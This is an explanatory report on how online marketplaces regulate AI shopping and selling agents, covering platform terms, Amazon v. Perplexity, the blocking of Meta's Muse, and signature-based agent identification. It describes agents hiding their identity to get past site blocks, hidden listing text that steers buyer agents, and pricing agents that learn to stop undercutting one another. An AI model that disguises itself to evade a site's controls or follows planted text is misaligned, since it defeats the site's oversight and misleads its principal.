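# How Online Marketplaces Can Govern AI Agents That Buy and Sell

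## How AI agents buy and sell, and what a marketplace controls

An online marketplace is a website, such as Amazon, eBay or Facebook Marketplace, where independent sellers trade with buyers under the operator's rules. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from someone, such as finding a kettle under $50 that arrives by Friday, and carries out the steps itself. In 2026 several technology companies released agents that can search shops, fill a basket and pay. Merchants use similar software to write listings, set prices and answer customers. Marketplaces wrote most of their rules for people, so operators now have to decide which agents to let in, how much to let them do, and who bears the loss when one goes wrong.

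### What the operator does, and how it earns money

A marketplace's operator decides which sellers may open an account and removes those who break the rules. It also ranks search results and hosts reviews. On most large sites, it takes the buyer's payment, passes the money to the seller after a delay, and rules on disputes over faulty or undelivered goods. These powers give it leverage over agents as well as people, because it can close the account an agent uses, lower a listing's rank or withhold a payout. Operators have less leverage on some sites. On Facebook Marketplace, for example, many buyers and sellers meet in person and settle in cash, so the operator sees the listing and the messages but not the sale.

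Where several sellers stock an identical product, Amazon shows it on a single page and picks one seller's offer as the default purchase, called the featured offer. Many sellers still call it the Buy Box. If three shops sell the same kettle at $41, $42 and $45, a shopper who presses the main purchase button buys from the shop Amazon has picked, and has to look further down the page to find the other two. Amazon considers delivery speed and the seller's record as well as price, so the cheapest shop does not always win. A seller who loses the featured offer can lose most of the sales of that product, and a good deal of selling software exists mainly to win it.

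Sellers pay the operator mainly through commission, which is a percentage of each sale, and advertising, usually paid for by the click, that puts their products near the top of the results. Suppose the commission on a $42 kettle is 15 per cent, or $6.30, and the seller also pays 60 cents a click and needs ten clicks to make one sale. Advertising then brings the operator $6, nearly as much as the commission. If an agent buys the kettle, the operator still earns the commission, but the agent may skip the advertisements or click on one, which costs the seller 60 cents even though no person sees it. The operator therefore has a financial reason, separate from any safety concern, to care how agents reach its site.

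### Kinds of agent

A buyer agent acts for a shopper and a seller agent acts for a merchant. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Buyer agents mostly deal with ordinary listings, but they can also deal with seller agents, for instance by haggling over a used bicycle through a site's message system.

It also matters who supplies the agent. A third-party agent comes from a company other than the marketplace operator, as when Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok shops on eBay. Operators also have their own agents. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Amazon and Walmart already had AI shoppers when Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Suppliers of third-party agents have money at stake too. Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases it completes, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the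 Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026).

Automated selling is much older than any of these products. Merchants have used repricing software for many years. Simple versions follow rules that the seller writes, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival but never going below $36. The software takes in a few numbers and outputs a price, so anyone who knows the rule and the rivals' prices can predict its next price.

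An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and pictures and chooses each step based on what it has read so far. The seller may tell it only to clear the stock by the end of the month, and let it decide whether to cut the price, rewrite the listing or message buyers who asked about the kettle last week. The agent may act differently on two runs with the same goal, and an operator who wants to predict what it will do has no short list of rules to inspect. Because the agent works from text, the wording of a listing or a review can change its behaviour, unlike a repricer's.

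### One purchase, two routes

A shopper wants a kettle under $50 by Friday. On the first route, the agent operates a web browser, either on the shopper's computer or on a server that the agent's supplier runs. It opens the marketplace signed in to the shopper's account, reads the page, and picks an action, such as typing "electric kettle", clicking a filter, or scrolling. It then reads the resulting page and picks another action, repeating this until the kettle is in the basket and the delivery address is filled in. With Muse, according to Sataua, the agent then shows the shopper the total for approval and pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe.

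This route needs nothing from the shop. The investment firm Activant Capital says the route's big advantage is reach, because an agent can at least attempt a purchase on any site it can load, including those of the many small merchants who will never build anything for agents.

The operator sees much the same things as it would if the shopper had done the clicking. It has the account and its history, the address, the payment details, the network address the visit came from, the order and timing of the clicks, and the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a program to a website and that the program can fake. Other signs, such as a form filled in faster than anyone types or a connection from a data centre, may suggest an agent but don't prove it, and an agent running on the shopper's own machine produces fewer of them. The operator does not see the instruction about price and date,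 the other shops the agent compared, or whether the shopper looked at the total before approving it. Companies that screen orders for fraud rely heavily on the habits of human shoppers. Forter's *Agentic Commerce*, a sales page from one such company, warns shops that those signals disappear when an agent buys. Forter sells a replacement for them, but its point about behaviour is sound, because pauses and mouse movements reveal little about a customer who was not at the keyboard.

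On the second route, the agent buys through an interface the merchant has opened, without loading any shop pages. The interface is a set of addresses on the merchant's servers to which software can send structured requests. The merchant supplies its catalogue as data, with prices and stock. The agent searches the data, then sends a request naming the kettle and the delivery address. The server returns the delivery options, the tax and the total. Once the shopper approves, the agent sends a payment token, which stands in for the card number. The server charges the token and returns an order number.

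Until recently, each agent needed a custom connection to each merchant, so ten agents and a thousand merchants would have required ten thousand connections. Activant Capital explains the two shared standards, OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, as solutions to that problem. Merchants can also build their own entry point for agents, and Walmart has one it calls an Agent Gateway. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Walmart began letting customers look for its deals through Muse in the week of Black Friday. The same agent can therefore use a shared standard with one merchant and a merchant's own entry point with another.

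Here the operator knows that software is buying, can require the agent to prove which software it is, and may also learn what the shopper asked for. Mastercard tells developers that an agent must meet the requirements of the card network it uses before it can transact. To be certified, the agent must confirm the shopper's identity, obtain explicit authorisation, never handle the raw card number, and record and pass on exactly what the shopper requested, including quantities and constraints. For the kettle, those constraints would include the $50 ceiling and the Friday deadline, which the operator does not see on the browser route. Because the shopper does not visit the site, the operator cannot see which products they linger over or show them an advertisement.

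In exchange, the marketplace controls which agents may connect and what data they get. If its interface returned only the featured offer for each product, an agent would not learn from it that two other shops sell the same kettle.

### How much agents were buying in late 2026

Published figures on AI and shopping measure at least three different things, which differ greatly in size. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on the period from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, separates visits by people who clicked a link in an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself.

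The first count is large and growing. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that AI traffic to American retail sites was 91 per cent higher than the year before, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72 per cent more often than others did. But Adobe measures people clicking on links, and a person who clicks through from a chatbot and pays is an ordinary customer. The second count produces the largest totals. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, published one such total in *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*. That sum is believable only if it includes a great many purchases that people made themselves.

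Agents placed few orders. Stripe recorded $20 million of them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting that Landymore relays, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025. That is about one dollar in 2,000, or less if Stripe's total grew this year. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives about one order in 6,150. The chief executive of Accenture Song, the marketing arm of the consultancy Accenture, put agents' share of American purchases on the two days at under 1 per cent and said it could reach 10 per cent next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). The estimate for this year is consistent with the other figures, but reaching 10 per cent would require growth of well over a hundredfold from Manic's figure.

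Growth on that scale has happened once already, though from almost nothing. Forter, whose figures cover the merchants that use its fraud screening, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the five days to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, but it doesn't give the number of orders. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of Muse and another consumer agent, Instinct. Both firms make their money from shops that worry about agents, and traffic is a poor guide to purchases. Of the agent traffic that the security company HUMAN Security examined in August 2025, 86.6 per cent went to product and search pages, and checkouts were rare.

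In the week of 23 November, Muse placed 53 per cent of the agent orders on Forter's network, Grok 19 per cent and ChatGPT 18 per cent. The average agent order this peak season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so agents are buying more than cheap household refills. The share of agent orders placed through shops' own pages rose from 15 per cent in the week of 7 September, when Muse had only just come out, to 80 per cent in the week of 23 November. On that route the operator sees least and has agreed to nothing. However, Forter's merchants are not a sample of marketplaces, and some of the largest sites block agents. Amazon is one of them, according to *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026), from the American radio programme Marketplace.

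The total is low partly because shoppers are reluctant to let AI pay for them. Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store on 22 September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, and 59 per cent of American consumers planned to use AI for their shopping over the Thanksgiving weekend, according to a National Retail Federation survey cited in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). But Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that while 54 per cent of adults had used AI for some shopping task, only 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72 per cent would not share their card details with AI. None of these figures covers seller agents, which may be considerably more common, since a merchant with 5,000 listings has more tedious work to hand over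 than a shopper buying one item.

### How agents could make a market worse

Agents have placed so few orders that most of the harm they could do to a marketplace is still predicted rather than observed, though people and simpler programs have caused nearly all of the same kinds of harm before.

- Agents can tie up goods, by filling baskets or reserving stock that they never pay for while other buyers find the shelf empty.
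- Sellers can steer a buyer agent's choice with wording or hidden text that would leave a human shopper unmoved.
- Anyone with a language model can falsify ratings, because a thousand different and plausible reviews now take minutes to write.
- Fraud becomes cheaper, since one person can run fake shops, fake customers and the correspondence between them.
- Pricing agents can raise prices by learning not to undercut one another, without any seller having agreed to it.
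- And when an agent buys the wrong thing or pays a swindler, the shopper, the agent's supplier, the merchant, the marketplace and the bank can each point to somebody else, so that the loss stays with whoever is least able to argue.

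## Platform rules on agents, and whether they can be enforced

Marketplace operators usually respond to a new problem by first changing their terms of use, the contract that buyers and sellers accept when they open an account. Since 2025, Amazon, eBay, Shopify and Depop (a fashion resale site that eBay bought in 2026) have all written rules on AI agents. Enforcing these rules is harder than writing them, because an agent in a shopper's browser can look just like the shopper, and the company that built the agent may never have agreed to the marketplace's terms.

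### What the platforms require

Amazon has separate rules for shoppers' agents and sellers' agents. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) for shoppers defines an agent as any software or service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for somebody else. Every request an agent sends to Amazon must include its name in the user-agent string, so a program called KettleFinder would identify itself as "Agent/KettleFinder". The agent may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. If asked whether it is a computer, it must answer truthfully. It must stop accessing Amazon if told to, and Amazon may limit any agent's access at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that the identification rule was still in place in September 2026.

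Obeying all of these rules does not give an agent the right to shop on Amazon. An agent that identifies itself makes it possible for Amazon to block it, while one that passes for a human may get in. Suppliers therefore have a reason to hide their agents unless Amazon can detect or penalize this.

The rules for sellers' agents took effect on 4 March 2026 as part of the Business Solutions Agreement, the contract between Amazon and its merchants. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, agents must identify themselves as automated systems, comply with a new Agent Policy at all times, and stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks them to. Merchants accepted the change by continuing to sell after that date.

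Sellers responded to the notice by asking which of their tools it covered. One worried that "automated software" could include the routine program they used to fetch new orders from Amazon and send back tracking numbers. Another asked about GETIDA, a service that recovers money Amazon owes to merchants who use its warehouses. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) found no official answer about GETIDA before publication, and no stated threshold for how automated a program must be to count as an agent. If Amazon defines "agent" as broadly for sellers as it does for shoppers, both tools could count, as could the simplest repricing software.

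EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Have 2 Weeks to Ensure Compliance of Tools They Use* (2026) summarises a law firm's blog post that takes a broad view of what Amazon's rules cover, including pricing, listing and inventory systems and the agencies that manage sellers' accounts. The post advises merchants to fit a "kill switch" in case Amazon orders them to turn a tool off. This is sensible, but a merchant with 5,000 listings also needs another way to change prices once the tool is off.

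eBay's user agreement already barred robots, scrapers and other automated means of access without eBay's express consent. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares that wording with the version in force from 20 February 2026, which adds examples of what is barred: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Because these are only examples and the ban covers all automated access, human review does not exempt an agent. An agent that finds a kettle on eBay and waits for the shopper's approval before paying still needs eBay's consent.

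eBay's stated purpose, in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (2026), is to keep interactions predictable and safe and to apply safeguards and usage limits. It does grant permission to some. According to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025), eBay had agreed in January 2025 to help OpenAI test Operator, an early shopping agent. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told the publication that every other retailer would do the same, accepting AI companies that signed a partnership and refusing the rest. Walmart fits that forecast. It made a deal to sell inside ChatGPT in October 2025, and within two months it had posted, and then deleted, guidance telling agents not to carry out transactions on its own site.

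Depop will adopt almost the same sentence as eBay on 1 January 2027, but only for American users. Elsewhere it keeps its older ban on scraping and bots, which does not mention shopping agents. Morton (2026), in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*, notes that Depop still expressly allows cross-listing tools, which post one item on several marketplaces at once. A seller who uses one must promptly take down anything that sells elsewhere, and must refund the buyer if the same item sells twice. Depop has thus told sellers which automation they may use and who pays when it goes wrong, as Amazon's sellers had asked Amazon to do.

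Shopify, which supplies the software behind many merchants' own online shops, has become more open to agents. In 2025 it barred them from completing a payment without a final human review. Modern Retail found the wording strikingly similar to that of eBay's later policy. On 28 September 2026 Shopify gave browser agents tools for its checkout. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, reported that an agent can use them to update the checkout and then place the order after the buyer confirms it. WebMCP lets a web page offer an agent named functions, such as "change the delivery address", so the agent does not have to work out which box to fill in.

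In October Shopify added a second path, which lets compatible agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare a purchase for the shopper to approve. The shopper does not need to sign in, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

Merchants had little say in this. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) reported that the checkout tools reached every Shopify store without merchants doing anything, and that Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn them off. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) found that a default setting also shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. A merchant who sells made-to-measure curtains and expects to lose money on every wrong order might well have preferred to wait.

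The American retailer Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others, according to *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026).

| Platform | Which agents it admits | Condition | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shoppers' agents | Those Amazon has not told to stay away | Give a name in every request; do not imitate a human | Blocking; closing the shopper's account |
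| Amazon, sellers' agents | Those Amazon has not told to stop | Identify as automated; follow the Agent Policy | Restricted access |
| eBay | Those with eBay's express permission | Set by eBay when it gives permission | Blocking; limiting or closing the account; legal action |
| Depop (US, from January 2027) | Those with Depop's express permission, and cross-listing tools | Cross-listing sellers remove sold items and bear the cost of double sales | Closing the account; holding a seller's money |
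| Shopify | Browser agents, and agents that use its catalogue | The shopper confirms the order | No specific penalty reported |
| Target | Some, for browsing | Varies | Blocking |

Shopify's condition and eBay's phrase about human review both depend on whether a person reviewed the order, which an operator often cannot observe. An agent's click on the button that places the order looks the same as the shopper's, and a shopper who approves each total without reading it has still technically reviewed the order.

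### How an operator can enforce its rules

The least forceful method is robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on a website that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. A program that complies fetches the file first, looks for its own name or a line addressed to all programs, and skips the pages listed there. eBay's file now includes the line "Checkouts are strictly for human users", as TechSpot reported. It disallows every automated agent except Google's shopping bot from the part of the site that holds shopping baskets. In December 2025 eBay also added blocks naming bots from Perplexity, Anthropic and Amazon, among others. Amazon's own file excludes crawlers from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to research that PPC Land cites.

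Nothing happens to a program that ignores the file. It was designed for crawlers, which visit millions of pages for search engines. Ordinary browsers don't read it, so an agent working inside a shopper's browser may not either. The file is more useful as notice, because a supplier whose bot eBay has publicly named will find it hard to argue later that it did not know the bot was unwelcome.

The user-agent string, which a program can fake, has the same weakness. If KettleFinder sends Chrome's usual string, the request looks to Amazon's server as if it came from Chrome. A cryptographic signature would make a false name much harder to use, but an agent can still omit the signature and pose as an ordinary browser.

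Operators therefore look for agents that do not announce themselves. PPC Land describes two of Amazon's methods. Fingerprinting combines small details of a visitor's browser and device into a pattern that the site can recognise again. A web application firewall filters requests by checking each one against a set of rules before it reaches the shop. If one agent always opens exactly six product pages, a second apart, Amazon can block that pattern until the agent's supplier changes it, and then Amazon's engineers have to find another. Tighter filters also catch some people, such as a customer who shops quickly from an office network. The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, updated its bot system in October 2026 after journalists showed that Meta's Muse could be used to tie up its stock.

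Operators can also act against the account. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders at its sole discretion. eBay's Canadian user agreement lets it limit, suspend or terminate accounts, and ConductAtlas' *eBay User Agreement* describes the same power in the American version. This is a serious threat to merchants who earn a living on the site. The threat is weaker against shoppers, because an operator that closes a shopper's account for using an agent loses a customer, while the agent's supplier loses almost nothing.

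The remaining option is to sue the supplier. eBay warns in its policy that unauthorised use of agents in its checkout may lead to legal action, and Amazon has already gone to court.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on request. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the appeal court's opinion, describes how the dispute began. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this after the Assistant started shopping there. A user-agent string showing that a customer had switched the agent on would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon found a way to identify and block the Assistant anyway.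 The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get back in.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under two anti-hacking statutes, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. Congress passed the federal act in 1984 against people who break into computers, but a company that suffers a loss can also sue under it. To do so, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and thereby obtained information. The computer had to be "protected", which now includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and the losses had to reach $5,000 within a year.

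Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out of its store until the case was decided. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, indicated that it was a close call but granted the injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the injunction during the appeal, heard the case on 11 June and set the injunction aside on 4 August.

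Amazon argued that the law should treat the Assistant's actions as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers decide what the Assistant does next. It also argued that the Assistant navigates pages by itself, whereas an ordinary browser displays them. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that brought a person's social networks together on one page. As part of a promotion, Power had messages sent through Facebook with its users' consent, and it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held Power liable. Amazon had likewise told Perplexity to stay out, and Perplexity had come in at its customers' invitation.

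Perplexity answered that "access" means gaining entry to a computer system, as the Supreme Court put it in 2021, and that no Perplexity computer had entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without Apple itself accessing the store's computers. Perplexity said the software had no intent beyond the user's instructions. It also cited BrandTotal, a 2022 case in which a lower court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users' screens.

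Several civil liberties groups also filed briefs. The judges thought the clearest account of the technology came from the brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed another. These groups had reason to care about a dispute between two companies because the federal act is mainly a criminal statute, and its words mean the same thing in a prosecution as in a lawsuit. If a court defined access broadly to protect a shop, prosecutors could use that definition too.

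The decision rests on how the Assistant works. Suppose a customer asks it to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's server, which sends it back. The Assistant takes a screenshot of what the browser displays and sends it to Perplexity's servers. They return an instruction, such as opening the second result, and the customer's browser makes the next request to Amazon. Perplexity receives pictures of Amazon's pages and influences every click, but its machines never communicate directly with Amazon's.

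Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, found that neither of the earlier cases settled the matter. In Power Ventures the court had assumed access without discussing it, and in BrandTotal the extension had only recorded data passively. Smith therefore turned to the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word refers to a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither, however capable. The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. It held that the customer had entered them, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Californian statute defines access more broadly, but it too concerns the person who accesses the computer, so that claim failed along with the federal one.

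The rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the person it might punish, also supported this conclusion. So did the consequences for customers. If Perplexity's access had been a crime, the customers who asked it to shop might have been guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser to buy things.

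The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had said the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product for a customer. The judges called this harm abstract and questioned how much customers who had chosen to use an agent would blame anyone else for its mistakes. On security, they noted Perplexity's claim that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described. Only one of the examples in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

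The judges' reading is convincing as an interpretation of a law against hacking, since the customer has an account and is entitled to open it. It is less satisfying as a way to decide who should be responsible for an agent, because so much depends on the path the data takes. Perplexity could run the same browser on its own servers with the same instructions. Amazon's shop would receive the same clicks, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's directly.

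### Claims and designs that remain open

The court did not decide how the statutes treat an agent that runs on its supplier's servers. Such a supplier would lack Perplexity's best fact, but could still argue that the customer is the one who enters and the remote browser is only a tool. The court also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's computers itself. It did not rule on authorisation, or on whether the cost of building blocking tools counts as a loss under the act. The case is not over, since the decision concerned a temporary order and Amazon's chances of success. Courts outside the western states do not have to follow it.

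Amazon can still bring other claims. The opinion does not address whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongful harm outside a contract. In a footnote, the judges added that their decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users, which points Amazon towards contract law. Its agent terms apply to anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", which is broad enough to describe a supplier. But a contract generally binds only the parties who accept it, and a customer's acceptance does not automatically commit Perplexity. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had itself agreed to the terms, or find another legal ground, such as a claim that Perplexity had encouraged customers to break their own agreements with Amazon.

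Amazon has a stronger claim against customers but less reason to use it. Any disputes with them will also be largely private. In September 2026, ConductAtlas detected a change in Amazon's terms that moves most customer disputes from the courts to individual private arbitration. A shopper whose account Amazon closes for using an agent could still contest the decision, but the outcome would set no precedent for other shoppers.

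In September the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation, which Amazon has not yet proved, could also matter for the hacking claims. The judges based their decision on the record before them, and an error about what Perplexity's servers do would affect the fact they relied on most.

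### The blocking of Muse

By then Amazon was dealing with a larger agent supplier, Meta, which had launched Muse that month. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from the sites Muse could use, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse. Shoppers who had sent the agent to the store saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The notice relies on Amazon's contract with the shopper, the only contract it certainly has in this dispute.

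Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that applications that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared Muse to a food delivery app. The comparison supports Amazon's position on openness, since a restaurant needs to know who is ordering for whom. It gives less support on consent, because a delivery app is a separate business that lists restaurants and takes orders for them, while a shopper who sends Muse to Amazon already has an account there and could place the same order by hand.

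Constantin also reports more specific complaints from Amazon, which said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon accused Muse of scraping account data and appearing to capture and store customers' login details. It also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is partly a commercial grievance. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage that the agent can use without reading. The two companies' claims about passwords can both be true, since Meta may well hold a shopper's password, as Amazon suspects, while keeping it hidden from the AI model. A marketplace could still reasonably worry about one company storing the logins of many of its customers.

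eBay's block came to light less directly. In November 2026 a reader told The Verge, a technology news site, that for several weeks Muse had compiled a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, with links, prices, shipping details and notes on condition. Then the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. According to Apetrei, who relays The Verge's report, eBay's spokesperson would not say whether the company had recently introduced new limits. She later said that there was no blanket ban, and that eBay allows AI search, discovery and some agent-assisted navigation in line with its policies. It blocks unauthorised scraping when it detects it, she said, including the collection of data to train AI models. eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment.

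The watch digest placed no orders, so a rule about buying without human review cannot explain the block. The general ban on automated access can explain it, but that ban would also cover the AI search that eBay says it allows. Meta could not have told from the agreement alone whether the digest was allowed. This ambiguity lets eBay decide case by case, but a supplier that wants its agent to comply has to ask first or risk being blocked.

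As of 12 November the block was also inconsistent. The Verge's searches gave varying results, and Muse sometimes sent people to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Shoppers there may see an old price or a watch that has already sold, and eBay cannot remove a dishonest seller from those sites. The blocks do not seem to have kept Muse out of shops in general, since it still led Forter's count of agent orders later that month.

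## Establishing which agent is acting, and for whom

A marketplace that admits some agents and blocks others needs to find out whether a visitor is software, whose software it is, which principal it acts for, and what that principal has authorised. Knowing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a shop may be certain that an order came from Muse but not know whether the shopper agreed to spend $60 or $600.

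### Why a name proves nothing

Because a shop's server cannot check a user-agent string, an agent can pass for another agent as easily as for a browser. A program that copies eBay's listings can identify itself as KettleFinder, so eBay may blame or trust the wrong company. Even an honest agent may need to send a browser's string, because some pages display properly only for browsers they recognise. Meunier and Major (2026) give these weaknesses as a reason for a new method. Their paper, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

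Network addresses are also a poor way to identify agents. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address identifies the cloud company, not the agent, and it may have a bad reputation because of an earlier customer. An agent's supplier could instead agree on a password with each shop, but it would need thousands of passwords and would struggle to replace them all after a leak.

### How an agent signs a request

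The method in the draft, known as Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. KettleFinder's supplier generates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key, in a file on its website. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it.

When KettleFinder asks a shop for a page, it attaches three pieces of information. The first is the address of the file that holds its public key. The second states which parts of the request the signature covers, when the agent made it, when it expires and which key it used. The third is the signature, which the agent computes from the parts it covers. The shop fetches the file, finds the key, checks the times and tests the signature against the request. A rival can copy KettleFinder's name and the address of its file, but it can't produce a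 valid signature without the private key.

The shop has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish its own key, visit the shop once so that the shop stores the key, and then sign a second request with it while giving KettleFinder's address. A shop that looked up only the key would find a valid signature and credit the request to KettleFinder. The supplier could not detect this, because the shop would never have opened the supplier's file.

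Someone who obtains a copy of a signed request may be able to send it again. If the signature covers only the shop's name, the copy works on every page of the shop until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The agent can restrict the copy to one page by also signing the page address. It can also sign a digest of the request's contents, but the draft does not require this. If a checkout request includes the delivery address and the signature doesn't cover the contents, someone could change the address and the signature would still be valid.

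A valid signature shows that someone with a key from KettleFinder's file signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the purchase. Most web requests are unsigned, so a marketplace cannot assume that a visitor without a signature is human. Amazon would still have needed its detection tools against Perplexity, which chose not to identify its agent.

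Signing is also easier when an agent runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can keep the private key there. If the agent runs in the customer's browser, as Perplexity's does, the supplier must either put a key on every customer's computer, where someone could extract it, or have its own servers sign each request.

### The card networks' registers

Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a website publish a key for checking their agent's signatures. Visa and Mastercard use the same signature method but add a register of agents. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists what a merchant needs to know before selling to an agent: whether the agent is legitimate, acts for a specific, authenticated user, and carries valid instructions from that user.

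The agent's developer registers with Visa, which puts the agent's public key in a directory. Each of the agent's signatures covers the merchant's site and the exact page, so a copied signature is useless elsewhere. Each signature also contains a nonce, a number that the agent uses only once.

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, can check an agent's signature on the merchant's behalf. As Lohe and Allen describe in *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare confirms that the signature is present, gets the key from the directory, and checks that the time is within the permitted window, which is one hour in their example. It rejects a nonce it has seen recently. It then reads a label stating whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, and tests the signature. A merchant can therefore let an agent browse without letting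 it buy.

With the shopper's consent, the agent can also pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the merchant has on file, which helps the merchant recognise a returning customer. But when the agent signs the request with its own key, the merchant relies on the agent to be truthful about whom it is acting for, and on Visa to have approved only truthful agents.

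The first specifications, from October 2025, applied only to Visa's own network. In late November 2026, Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* still described the aim as recognising "Visa-approved AI agents". Mastercard has its own directory, and its *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* confirms that Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, also builds on Web Bot Auth. The underlying standard is unfinished. Meunier and Major's draft dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

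### Agent tokens and mandates

Card companies can restrict where a payment token works. Mastercard ties each agent token to one user and one agent, with spending limits that the cardholder sets, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Infrastructure Problem Behind AI Shopping*. A shopper who uses two agents would therefore have two tokens for the same card, and a bank could cancel one without affecting the other. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for the card the shopper has chosen, which preserves the shopper's rewards. Using that card also stops an agent's supplier from steering payments to a card of its own.

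In September 2025 Mastercard said it would enable all its American cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season. In June 2026 it added a service for automated payments between machines, in which it gives every agent a credential. In November, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard had since partnered with OpenAI. Enabling a card only makes it possible to pay through an agent, and agents still accounted for a tiny share of spending that month.

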